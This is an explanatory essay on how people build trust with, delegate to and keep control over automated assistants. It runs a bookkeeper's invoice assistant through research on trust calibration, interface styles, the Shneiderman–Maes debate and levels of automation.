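# How people begin and keep up working relationships with automated systems through interfaces, and the effects on control and trust

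## What it means to have a working relationship with an automated system

A working relationship with an automated system is a lasting pattern of interaction in which a person and a system each adjust to what the other does. People have long worked alongside autopilots, ships' navigation systems and paper mill controllers, and office staff now work alongside software assistants that read documents, write to people and spend money. The person works through an interface, which is everything they use to instruct the system, see what it does, and change or stop it. The interface largely determines how much control the person keeps and how much they come to trust the system. Research on these relationships draws on automation engineering and the social psychology of relationships between people.

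A bookkeeper in a firm of a dozen people might use an automated assistant to handle the invoices that suppliers email. The assistant reads each invoice, compares it with the order, writes to the supplier if the figures disagree, and pays. It may pay up to 500 euros without asking her. After eight months, she knows that it misreads handwritten delivery notes, and it has a saved instruction from her that one printing firm always bills in two halves. This could be described as a relationship or as a few thousand separate uses of a program.

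### What the definition requires

People say they have relationships with their computers, just as they do with their cars and pets. To explain what this could mean, *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) uses a definition from the social psychologist Harold Kelley. Two people have a relationship when their behaviour is interdependent, so that a change in the state of one produces a change in the state of the other. The relationship lies in the interaction between them, which has a pattern particular to that pair beyond what their roles prescribe.

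In *Analyzing Close Relationships*, Kelley, Berscheid and colleagues (1983) explain what a relationship is by imagining a visitor from outer space called Dyas, who has to start from what anyone could see and hear. Dyas notices that certain pairs of people are often together and begins to record events, meaning any changes in a person that the observer considers important. Each person's events form a chain. If one partner's harsh words regularly come before the other's tears, Dyas infers a causal connection between the two chains. Kelley and colleagues treat such connections as necessary for a relationship to exist.

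Interdependence alone is too weak a test of a relationship with a machine, because even a pocket calculator passes it. The owner presses keys, the display changes, and the owner does something different as a result. But the calculator behaves the same way regardless of how it was used before. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) list two further features of human relationships that the calculator lacks: continuity, where past interactions shape later ones, and irreplaceability, where the relationship would lose its character if either partner were replaced. Frequent use is not enough either. Kirk and colleagues point out that people in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their phones, yet the phone remains a channel to other people.

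Frequent contact doesn't always create a relationship between humans either. *Understanding relationships* gives the example of a customer who goes regularly to the same shop, where every visit goes as if it were the first. Bickmore and Picard cite surveys of 1,200 people by Gutek and colleagues, which distinguish three kinds of dealings between customers and providers. In a service relationship, the customer expects to deal with the same provider again. In a pseudorelationship, they expect to deal with the same firm but a different person, and in a service encounter, they expect no further dealings. Customers in service relationships reported trusting and knowing their providers more than the other customers did. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The company behind it can replace the underlying model overnight, leaving the bookkeeper with the same supplier but, in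 a sense, a different worker. If her instructions survive the change, though, much of the pattern does too.

A harder case is a system that never changes while its user does. Someone who has used one spell-checker for ten years knows which of its suggestions to skip. Bickmore and Picard would give this some weight, since people maintain relationships partly by doing everyday tasks together, and they think routine use of a computer has the same side effect even when nobody designed it to be social. But only the user adjusts here, so "habit" seems the better word. The bookkeeper's corrections, by contrast, change what the assistant does next month, and its mistakes change what she checks, which is enough for a working relationship.

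*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes relationships between people and AI as layered, because the company that provides the AI mediates and shapes the interaction. Kelley and colleagues distinguish the events inside an interaction from "causal conditions", the steadier factors outside it that change its course. One of their examples is a couple who say "we" less often whenever one partner's mother comes to stay. The company that provides the bookkeeper's system is likewise a causal condition.

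### A partner with nothing at stake

One objection is that the assistant has nothing at stake. If a supplier cuts the firm off, the bookkeeper has to deal with the consequences. Lee and See (2004) make a related point in their review, *Trust in automation*. People who trust each other are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and how each is seen by the other affects how they behave. This symmetry doesn't exist between a person and a machine. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), which compares companion chatbots with fifty years of research on close relationships, says that people and chatbots influence each other, but that a chatbot makes only superficial requests, so its user never has to negotiate with it or give anything up for it.

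Kelley and colleagues define a relationship mainly by patterns of behaviour rather than feelings. They count emotions and thoughts among the events in each partner's chain, and every chain they describe belongs to a person, but they require only a causal connection between the chains, which can hold even when the chains are made up of quite different events. Bickmore and Picard extend the definition to machines. They defend this by reviewing the main ways social scientists represent relationships, including as patterns of interaction, as things partners provide for one another, and as costs and benefits, and they find nothing that would prevent a computer from eventually filling the role of a partner.

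Kirk and colleagues argue that the user's perception of being in a relationship is what mainly counts, and that whether the AI reciprocates is "largely irrelevant". This definition suits companion chatbots, but it can miss cases such as a bookkeeper who regards her AI assistant as office equipment yet has stopped opening the invoices it pays. She depends on the assistant whether or not she perceives a relationship with it, so a definition based on the user's behaviour is more useful for questions of control.

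Loyalty and goodwill are central reasons for trusting a colleague. A machine has neither, though Lee and See note that it has a purpose its designers gave it. People seem to respond to this difference. Lee and See report an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a human operator but was really the same controller. Participants who believed they had a human partner delegated more readily when they thought they came across as untrustworthy. For those who knew they were using an automatic controller, how they came across made no difference, and their trust in the controller was more closely related to their decisions to delegate. A possible explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they carry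 it alone with a machine.

### The working alliance

Psychotherapy researchers have a more detailed way to describe working relationships. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) described the alliance between a person who seeks change and a person who helps them as having three parts: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and a bond. He thought the idea would also apply to students and teachers. In a footnote, he tentatively applied it to prisons, where staff and inmates tend to settle on an understanding that gets everyone through with as little upset as possible. The prison example is more relevant to office software, because a bookkeeper isn't asking her software assistant to change her.

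Suppose she wants suppliers paid promptly, but the firm's owner has set the assistant to hold on to cash for as long as the contracts allow. The assistant then makes every payment on the last permitted day. It is working correctly, but she and the assistant lack agreement on goals. Agreement on tasks concerns the steps, such as whether the assistant queries every discrepancy or ignores one of four cents. Horvath and Marx, writing about counselling, add that both sides must see the tasks as relevant and effective, and that each must accept responsibility for carrying them out. A program can't accept responsibility in that sense, so the responsibility stays with her, and agreement with a machine means only that what the system does matches what the person wants.

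The bond is the liking and personal regard in the relationship. Its importance depends on the work. Bordin expected liking each other to matter more to two people who would meet three times a week for several years than to two who would part within three months. A bond can also grow without the rest of the alliance changing. When Bickmore and Picard gave some users of an exercise program a friendlier adviser, those users had higher scores for the bond than the other users, but the two groups did not differ significantly on tasks or goals.

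### Trust, reliance, control, authority and mental models

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Other researchers have defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using a sequence from older work on attitudes, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it.

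Whether people rely on an automated system depends not only on trust but also on factors such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. People also rely on systems they don't fully trust. On the last working day of the month, with a colleague off sick and 150 invoices waiting, a bookkeeper will rely on an automated assistant that she has caught in two errors that week. The payment log would then overstate her trust in it.

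Control is the person's ability to determine what the system does, including changing or stopping it in time. An airline passenger may trust the autopilot completely but has no control over it. Some definitions of trust explicitly allow for this. In the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used, people who trust another party accept vulnerability "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party.

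Authority is what the system may do without a person's approval. The person's control depends on how much authority the system has, but also a lot on timing. Suppose the assistant may pay any sum, but each payment waits for a day in a queue from which the bookkeeper can delete it. She keeps a good deal of control despite the assistant's wide authority, provided she checks the queue. If the assistant may pay only up to 50 euros, but instantly and irreversibly, she has almost no control over those payments, even though its authority is narrow.

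A working relationship also depends on the person's mental model, which is their idea of what the system can do, what it is doing now and why. Without an accurate model, a person can have formal control but not know when to use it. Lee and See describe how the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground. Officers who believe their ship is where it should be have no reason to take over, even if they are free to do so at any moment. A better manual cannot fully solve this problem because, on Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely.

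It therefore matters how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the assistant went from misreading one invoice in a hundred to misreading ten, and the bookkeeper's trust barely changed, her trust would have poor resolution. Their third term, specificity, is whether trust attaches to the right function or the right moment. The bookkeeper would do well to trust the assistant with printed invoices and doubt it with handwritten notes, because a single level of trust would be wrong for both.

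Parasuraman and Riley (1997) give four terms for what people do with automation, including *use*, *misuse* and *disuse*. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, or relying on the system when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. *Disuse* is underreliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers.

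False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often happen because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose one invoice in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector catches 99% of frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices. In a thousand invoices it will raise about eleven alarms, and ten of those will be false, so it is understandable if a bookkeeper learns to ignore it.

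*Abuse* is the fault of designers who automate functions, and managers who introduce the automation, without due regard for how people will then perform. People are left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. Suppose the firm's owner installs the assistant, doubles the number of invoices and tells the bookkeeper to keep an eye on things, and she misses a bad payment. Her mistake will look like misuse, but the owner's abuse came first. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

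The labels need care because reliance comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge about their own simplified treatment, and because someone can rely on a wrong output without having judged badly. A person who checks one invoice in fifty, from a system that errs once in a thousand, will occasionally let a wrong one through but may still be using their time sensibly.

### Four ways of working, and what keeps the relationship going

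How a person is working with the system at a given moment also affects what they can notice and correct. The bookkeeper can direct the assistant step by step, telling it to open an invoice, compare it with the March order, and show the difference. She can delegate by giving it a goal and limits, such as paying everything due this week but nothing over 500 euros, and leaving the steps to it. She can have it stop at an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse one proposed action before the assistant carries it out. The assistant can also be a proactive system, which offers help or acts without being asked on that occasion, for example by messaging her that a supplier's bank details have changed.

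Between these occasions, the relationship continues through her experience of how the assistant has performed, the bond, and persistent memory, which is information about her that the system keeps from one session and uses in later ones.

| | Who starts | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ways of working** | | | |
| Directing step by step | The person, at every step | Each result before the next step | The next step; they can stop at any point between steps |
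| Handing over a task | The person, once, with a goal and limits | Progress reports, or only the outcome | The goal and limits beforehand; the work in progress, if the interface allows interruption; afterwards, only what is reversible |
| Approving actions one at a time | The system, with a request, usually inside a task the person began | One proposed action and the details in the prompt | Whether that action goes ahead |
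| Being approached | The system, unasked | An offer, a warning, or news of something already done | Their response; often also when the system may interrupt or act |
| **What sustains the relationship** | | | |
| Experience of performance | Neither; it builds up with use | Results, and those errors that come to light | How much they rely and how much they check |
| Memory | Either: the person states a preference, or the system stores one | Sometimes a list of stored items, sometimes only the effects | Individual entries, if the interface lets them correct or delete these |
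| Bond | Either: a friendly manner in the system, or regard that grows in the person | Tone, and references to earlier conversations | The system's manner, if there is a setting for it; their own feelings, only partly |

A single invoice can pass through all four ways of working. On Tuesday the assistant messages the bookkeeper, unasked, that the printing firm's bill is higher than usual. She tells it to open the order and list the quantities. They differ from the bill, so she leaves the assistant to settle the matter with the firm. On Thursday a prompt appears for her to approve a payment of 640 euros. It shows only a name, a sum and two buttons. She has seen the order but none of the correspondence, so all she knows about why the sum is 640 euros is what she remembers from Tuesday.

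## Directing a system step by step: commands, screen controls and conversation

The bookkeeper was directing her assistant step by step when she told it to open the printing firm's order and then list the quantities. People commonly direct systems this way through typed commands, direct manipulation or conversation. With typed commands, they write instructions in a fixed vocabulary and grammar. With direct manipulation, they act on a visible object, such as by dragging a file into a folder, and see the result at once. In conversation, they say or type what they want in everyday language, and the system replies in everyday language too.

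The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the edited record of two public debates, he says that people using such systems select things by pointing, act in small steps that they can reverse, and see the effect of each action within a tenth of a second. A "Pay now" button doesn't meet these criteria, even though it is visible and easy to click, because clicking it again doesn't return the money. A single program can also mix forms of control. In a spreadsheet, typing a new number into a cell is direct manipulation, while writing a formula is closer to typing a command.

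Commands, screen controls and conversation differ in what a person has to know before starting, what they can see as they go, and how they find out that something has gone wrong.

| | What the person must know beforehand | What stays visible | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | The names of commands and objects, and the order to put them in | The commands typed so far and whatever the program prints | A misspelt command brings an error message; a valid command applied to the wrong thing often brings none |
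| Direct manipulation | What the object looks like and roughly where to find it | The object itself, before and after the change | The object looks wrong, if the person is looking at the right part of it |
| Conversation | What to ask for, and enough about the subject to judge the reply | The text of the exchange, but often not the thing under discussion | Often only through a check elsewhere, because a wrong reply can read as well as a right one |

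### The two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985), by the cognitive scientists Edwin Hutchins, James Hollan and Donald Norman, describes two gaps between people and the systems they use. The gulf of execution lies between what a person intends and the actions the system permits. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to mark an invoice as disputed, but her program offers only "hold" and "reject". She has to work out which is closer to what she means, and then find it. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the system and the person's understanding of it. If the invoice vanishes from her list after she clicks "hold", she may not know whether she has put it on hold or deleted it.

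Practice can hide a gulf without narrowing it. Someone who has typed an awkward command every day for years stops noticing that it is awkward, but a new colleague will find it as hard as that person first did.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman also contrast two ways to think of an interface, as a partner that people talk to about a world they can't see or as a world in which they act. Command languages and today's chatbots fit the first idea, because people use words to tell the system what to do with an invoice. A direct manipulation screen fits the second, because the picture of the invoice behaves as if it were the invoice.

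Acting on objects in an on-screen world also has drawbacks, as the three acknowledged. People can easily point at one object, but it is harder to point at a whole class of objects, or at something that isn't on the screen. The bookkeeper can drag one old invoice into an archive, but can't drag a description such as "every unpaid invoice over 90 days old from a supplier we no longer use." A single typed command, or a single sentence to an assistant, could deal with all of those invoices.

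### One correction, three ways

Suppose the printing firm has delivered 80 boxes of envelopes at 10 euros each and billed them on two invoices, 2207 and 2208, for 40 boxes each. Four boxes in the second delivery arrived soaked, so the bookkeeper wants to reduce invoice 2208 to 36 boxes, or 360 euros. In each form of interface, the change is mistakenly made to invoice 2207.

With typed commands, she has to remember the form of the instruction, such as `set 2208 qty 36`. She types 2207 by mistake. The program would have rejected a misspelt "qty", but 2207 is a real invoice with a real quantity, so the program makes the change and waits for the next command, with the wrong digit in the line above as the only sign of her mistake.

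With screen controls, a user picks an invoice from a list, clicks on the quantity, 40, and types 36. The total immediately drops from 400 to 360 euros. She has opened the wrong invoice, number 2207, and the delivery date next to the quantity is two weeks too early for the one she wanted. She may overlook the date, but it is already on the screen, and she can undo the change with one click.

In conversation, she can ask the assistant to correct the invoice without giving an invoice number or a command. She writes that four boxes of envelopes arrived soaked. The assistant finds two invoices for envelopes, changes the first, which is the wrong one, and replies that the invoice now comes to 36 boxes and 360 euros. She can't detect the mistake from this reply, because it would also have been true if the assistant had changed the right invoice.

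Conversation has nearly closed the gulf of execution here, since she only had to say what had happened. The gulf of evaluation is at least as wide as it was with the command line, where she could have seen the wrong number in the command she mistyped. This time she made no slip, but her request was ambiguous, and the assistant chose an interpretation without showing her.

A better-designed assistant could ask which of the two invoices she means, or show her invoice 2207 with the new figure marked and a button to undo the change. A badly designed screen could hide the delivery date behind a menu. The form of an interface mainly determines how much she can see without asking.

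### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

By the 1990s, direct manipulation was the normal way to use a personal computer, and some researchers thought it was reaching its limits. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted to add software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act on the user's behalf. She and Shneiderman debated the idea at two conferences in early 1997.

Shneiderman argued mainly from demonstrations. One plotted about 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and anyone could see that many cases had taken longer. Some dots formed odd lines, which his team first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found that the cases came from police drug raids in one county on one day, all with the same charge of narcotics possession. Shneiderman doubted that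 anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

In the same example, a chatbot could have told someone in seconds whether any county had sent in a batch of drug cases on one day, but only if they had thought to ask.

He also argued that people can take responsibility for the results of their actions if they understand what is on the screen and can predict what those actions will do. He objected to calling software "intelligent" or "autonomous" because the words suggested that the computer was responsible for failures a programmer or operator had caused.

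Maes replied that computing had changed since researchers invented direct manipulation. Back then, a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. The web was vast and disorganised, and it changed without the user doing anything. Most of its users had no training, and they were using computers for more and more tasks. She argued that overloaded people eventually have to delegate, and that a better interface wouldn't remove that need. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

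This is a good reply to the claim that people always want control, but a weaker one to the argument about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents and saw no special problem with this, since the same was true of any software. But while a car's owner can usually tell whether the mechanic has fixed it, the bookkeeper may not learn for months that her assistant has corrected the wrong invoice.

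Both made concessions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user, accepting adaptation in the parts the user doesn't see, as when a car's engine adjusts to the temperature while the pedal keeps working as the driver expects. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and can't replace it, that users must be able to bypass them, and that the most successful ones so far were nearly invisible. She also said she had worked only on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a dull web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. That is the most important concession in the debate for anyone who wants to use her arguments to support software that pays bills.

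Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. At their second debate, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, photographed the event with that camera, not knowing that it focused only on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Almost all the pictures showed a sharp poster behind blurred speakers. The camera had been easy to use, and nobody knew that anything was wrong until Shneiderman looked through the slides. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and possibly the manufacturer for giving the user too little feedback.

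In the textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) trace mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the system can start a step, back to the debate. They also note that researchers were having a similar argument more than twenty years later.

Both debaters doubted the value of speech. Maes found it ambiguous and slow at conveying information, and wanted it mainly for people whose hands were busy, or as a second channel for someone already pointing at something. Shneiderman went further and judged natural language in general unsuccessful, because several commercial products that answered typed questions about databases had disappeared. Language models have since made that judgement outdated, but his objection to speech has held up better. He said that speaking uses the short-term memory people need for solving problems, whereas they can point while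 they think. More accurate speech recognition doesn't solve this problem, because speaking still uses that memory. A spoken reply also leaves nothing on the screen to look back at.

### Is conversation easier to use but harder to check?

Shneiderman ended by asking researchers to test real users on real tasks instead of arguing about which systems felt natural. Recent experiments with language models have done some of this, often by comparing a chatbot with a dashboard, which is a screen of charts and tables that users can filter.

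In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, mostly with a background in computer science, use both a chatbot and a dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory. Twelve rated the chatbot as more useful and two the dashboard. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. But when they needed to be confident, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. The participants' results were less clear-cut than their preferences. They were reliably faster with the chatbot in two of the four tasks and more accurate with it in one.

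In the interviews, people said the dashboard let them see the underlying figures. Some who doubted the chatbot had asked it the same question again to see whether the answer changed. This is a weak check, because a system that misreads the question the same way both times will repeat its wrong answer. On the dashboard, one person zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back, and others had to note down figures by hand. Still, one participant found dashboards useful when people don't yet know what to ask, as in Shneiderman's example.

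The same team then ran a larger experiment with people closer to the real users. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries each either a chatbot or a dashboard, both using the same invented year of factory data. The managers did three tasks, always from the easiest to the hardest. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required them to combine more information. After each task, they rated how demanding it had been.

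The chatbot users found the work less demanding. The difference was largest in the easiest task and less than half as large, but still present, in the hardest.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

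Across the three tasks combined, neither interface was reliably more accurate or faster. The chatbot was clearly faster in the easiest task, but the dashboard's apparent speed advantage in the other two could be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether the accuracy gap in the easiest task is reliable. However, the chatbot's advantages in accuracy and speed were reliably smaller in the hardest task than in the easiest. Figliè and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an older experiment by Speier and Morris, where people were more accurate with text queries on simple tasks but did better with a visual interface on complex ones.

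One explanation is that a dashboard keeps several figures in view at once, while a chatbot user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. But because everyone did the tasks in the same order, the dashboard users may just have been learning their way around. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters because a manager who opens the dashboard every morning will get past the learning stage, unlike one who needs it only twice a year.

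Some of the chatbot's speed may also have come from the experiment's use of questions that were already written. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted in some or all of the wording at least once, and those 29 finished about a minute faster on average than the rest. At work, the bookkeeper has to notice that something is odd and write the question herself.

Figliè and colleagues asked the managers how likely they would be to act on the information they had received, which measures their stated intention to rely on the system rather than their trust in it. Chatbot users were no more willing than dashboard users to act solely on the information, or to act on it with a second opinion from a colleague. But if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool, chatbot users were more willing to act on it than dashboard users. This fits the idea that conversation leaves people wanting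 something to check against. However, this was the only clear result of the three, and the team had written the questions for the study and not yet validated them.

The team found no consistent evidence for another of its predictions, that the dashboard would put people with poor data skills at a greater disadvantage. The managers rated their own skills, which may have hidden real differences. Both studies used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current assistant might well do better on the hardest task. One author holds a senior position at Zerynth, whose analytics platform was the dashboard in the first study and the basis for the dashboard in the second.

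Neither study shows whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes. To test that, researchers need to know when the system is wrong and what the person would have decided without it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports such a test with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. One group got only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations of it, such as which details about the applicant had counted most. Some used a dashboard, some used a chat in which they mostly chose from set questions, and some chatted freely with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

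When participants were right at first and the AI system was wrong, those who saw no explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average. The average was 29% with the dashboard, 23% with the basic guided chat and 11% with the GPT-4 assistant. The difference between the guided chat and the dashboard could be due to chance, but the GPT-4 group did reliably worse than the dashboard group. However, people in the basic guided chat were more likely than those without explanations to drop a wrong answer when the AI was right. Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups, and every group averaged below the 70% that the AI system achieved alone.

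These figures rest on few cases, since the AI system was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. The GPT-4 group was added later and was not in the preregistered plan, so its result needs repeating. According to the abstract, conversation gave people a better understanding of the system and more trust in it than the dashboard did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The GPT-4 group also did worse than the other groups with explanations on one objective measure, which was how closely the details people named as most important matched those that had driven the prediction.

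Conversation wasn't quicker here, either. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the group without explanations. Despite the extra time, more explanation led to more overreliance. He and colleagues suggest that participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This would explain the overreliance, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

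The dashboard in the loan experiment made people worse at resisting bad advice, but this doesn't contradict the factory studies, because the two dashboards showed different things. The one in the factory studies showed the factory's own figures, so a manager could use it to check whether a claim was true. The one in the loan experiment showed why the AI system had made its prediction, which it could do even when the prediction was wrong. A dashboard helps people check a system's advice only if it shows evidence that doesn't come from the system's own reasoning.

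The first half of the claim holds for simple questions, because people found conversation less demanding and got their answers sooner. The second half has weaker support. People say they want to check a chatbot's answers against another source, and in one experiment those who talked to a chatbot were the least likely to stand by a correct answer. Nobody in these studies had to find an error like the one in invoice 2207, where the reply is accurate but the change is in the wrong place.

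Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a dashboard, so that an assistant answers a question and then takes the user to the relevant part of the dashboard. Maes proposed a similar combination in 1997, in which an agent would highlight promising films in one of Shneiderman's displays. With this kind of design, the bookkeeper would see the assistant's reply about the 36 boxes beside the open invoice 2207, with the delivery date in view. Figliè and colleagues caution that moving between a conversation and a screen may itself take effort, and that researchers still need to find out when the combination works better than either form alone.

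## Handing over a task, supervising it and taking it back

When a bookkeeper stops directing her automated assistant and leaves it to settle a printing firm's bill, she is delegating. She sets a goal, that the firm gets the right sum, and a limit, that she sees any payment over 500 euros first. She lets the assistant decide whom to write to and how often to send reminders.

Delegating a task differs from directing it because the assistant chooses the steps, and from abandoning it because the person's limits still apply and she can take the work back. Some cases are hard to classify. If she writes out twenty steps for the assistant to run overnight, she is still directing it, since it has nothing to decide, but she can't correct step four before step five because she sees no results until morning. A standing instruction that nobody has looked at for four months is even harder to classify.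 Formally, she has delegated the work, since the limits apply and the stop button works. In practice, she has nearly abandoned it, because nobody knows enough about the work to tell when to press the button.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale for describing how much of a task a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels are given here roughly as later authors usually quote them, with a disputed invoice as the example.

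| Level | What the computer does | With a disputed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The bookkeeper reads it, decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Pay, hold, query or reject |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Hold or query |
| 4 | Suggests one | Query |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the query when she clicks |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Sends the query at noon unless she cancels it |
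| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends it and leaves her a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Sends it and records it in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | Sends it and messages her only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Sends it, with no report and no means of intervening |

The scale measures more than how much work the assistant does. The assistant does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what the bookkeeper is told about it. Level 6 covers veto periods of both ten seconds and a whole day, although a bookkeeper at lunch could use only the longer one.

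A single scale also does not show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, two invoice assistants that wait for the bookkeeper's click before paying are both at level 5. One reads the post, does the comparison and shows her a sum. The other only prepares the payment and leaves the reading and comparing to her. Her click is a much better check on the payment with the second assistant, because she has seen the invoice.

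Which functions people hand over to a computer can affect how well they recover when it fails. In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task while the researchers varied which functions the computer performed and made it fail several times. In normal running, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but after a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A trial period without failures would therefore have favoured having the computer carry out the actions.

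*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* points out that giving a machine most of the work of carrying out a function may also create a new supervision task, and that even experts can find it hard to assign a system to a level. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The levels and functions are useful for describing a design precisely, but much less reliable for predicting how people will cope with it.

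### Choosing how much to spell out

Managers usually vary how much detail they give when they delegate. They tell an experienced colleague to deal with the printing firm, and give a new one a page of instructions. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed delegation interfaces to give people the same freedom with machines. The user chooses how much detail to specify each time they hand over a task.

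Miller and Parasuraman modelled delegation to a machine on a sports team's playbook. Players who have practised a move need only its name, but the captain can still change part of it. Similarly, the person and the machine share a breakdown of the task into parts and subparts. The person can give an instruction at any level, specify some details, add limits, and leave the rest to the machine. They described a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

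The bookkeeper could ask only for this week's bills to go out, or she could add that the printing firm comes last and that the assistant should query any difference above five euros. Each addition takes time, and if she specifies everything, she is back to directing each step. The difficult part is making sure that she and the assistant break the task down in the same way. If the assistant counts accepting a credit note as part of "settle the bill" and she doesn't, flexibility in how she gives instructions won't prevent the surprise.

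The system can instead change the division of labour. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) calls this adaptive automation, which assigns functions to the person or the machine in real time to manage workload and improve performance. This spares people a decision when they are busiest, but they may not know which jobs are currently theirs. Miller and Parasuraman therefore preferred to let the person decide the division of labour.

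### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a more recent scheme, based on five roles that a user can have with an AI agent, meaning software that uses AI models to take actions. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed the agent to work without its user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it has to consult someone before every action, while a simple one can have a lot.

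| Role | What the person does | Controls the role requires | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and leads the work; the agent helps | The person manages the plan; the agent acts only when called on or after approval | The bookkeeper goes through the post and asks for a comparison when she wants one |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Each can hand work to the other, and both can see progress | The assistant queries small differences while she deals with the printing firm; she can take over any of its drafts |
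| Consultant | Supplies knowledge and preferences; the agent does most of the work | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond approving or refusing | It asks her how the firm usually bills; she can pause it and request changes |
| Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | Requests for approval, with conditions the person can set | It pays up to 500 euros and asks her about anything larger |
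| Observer | Watches | An emergency off-switch | It pays everything; she can read the log and shut it down |

The names are a little misleading. A consultant sounds more senior than a collaborator but has less control. The collaborator can rewrite the assistant's letter to the printing firm, while the consultant may only be able to ask the assistant to rewrite it. Someone who approves every action is closer to this scheme's operator than to its approver, because the agent can do nothing without them.

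How much an approver's role differs from an observer's depends on how the person behaves. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where users who have lost interest approve whatever they see. A bookkeeper who clicks "yes" without reading, for example, is in effect an observer, despite having an approver's controls. Feng and colleagues also conclude that an agent that needs a simple approval to earn revenue carries similar risks to one that can earn it alone.

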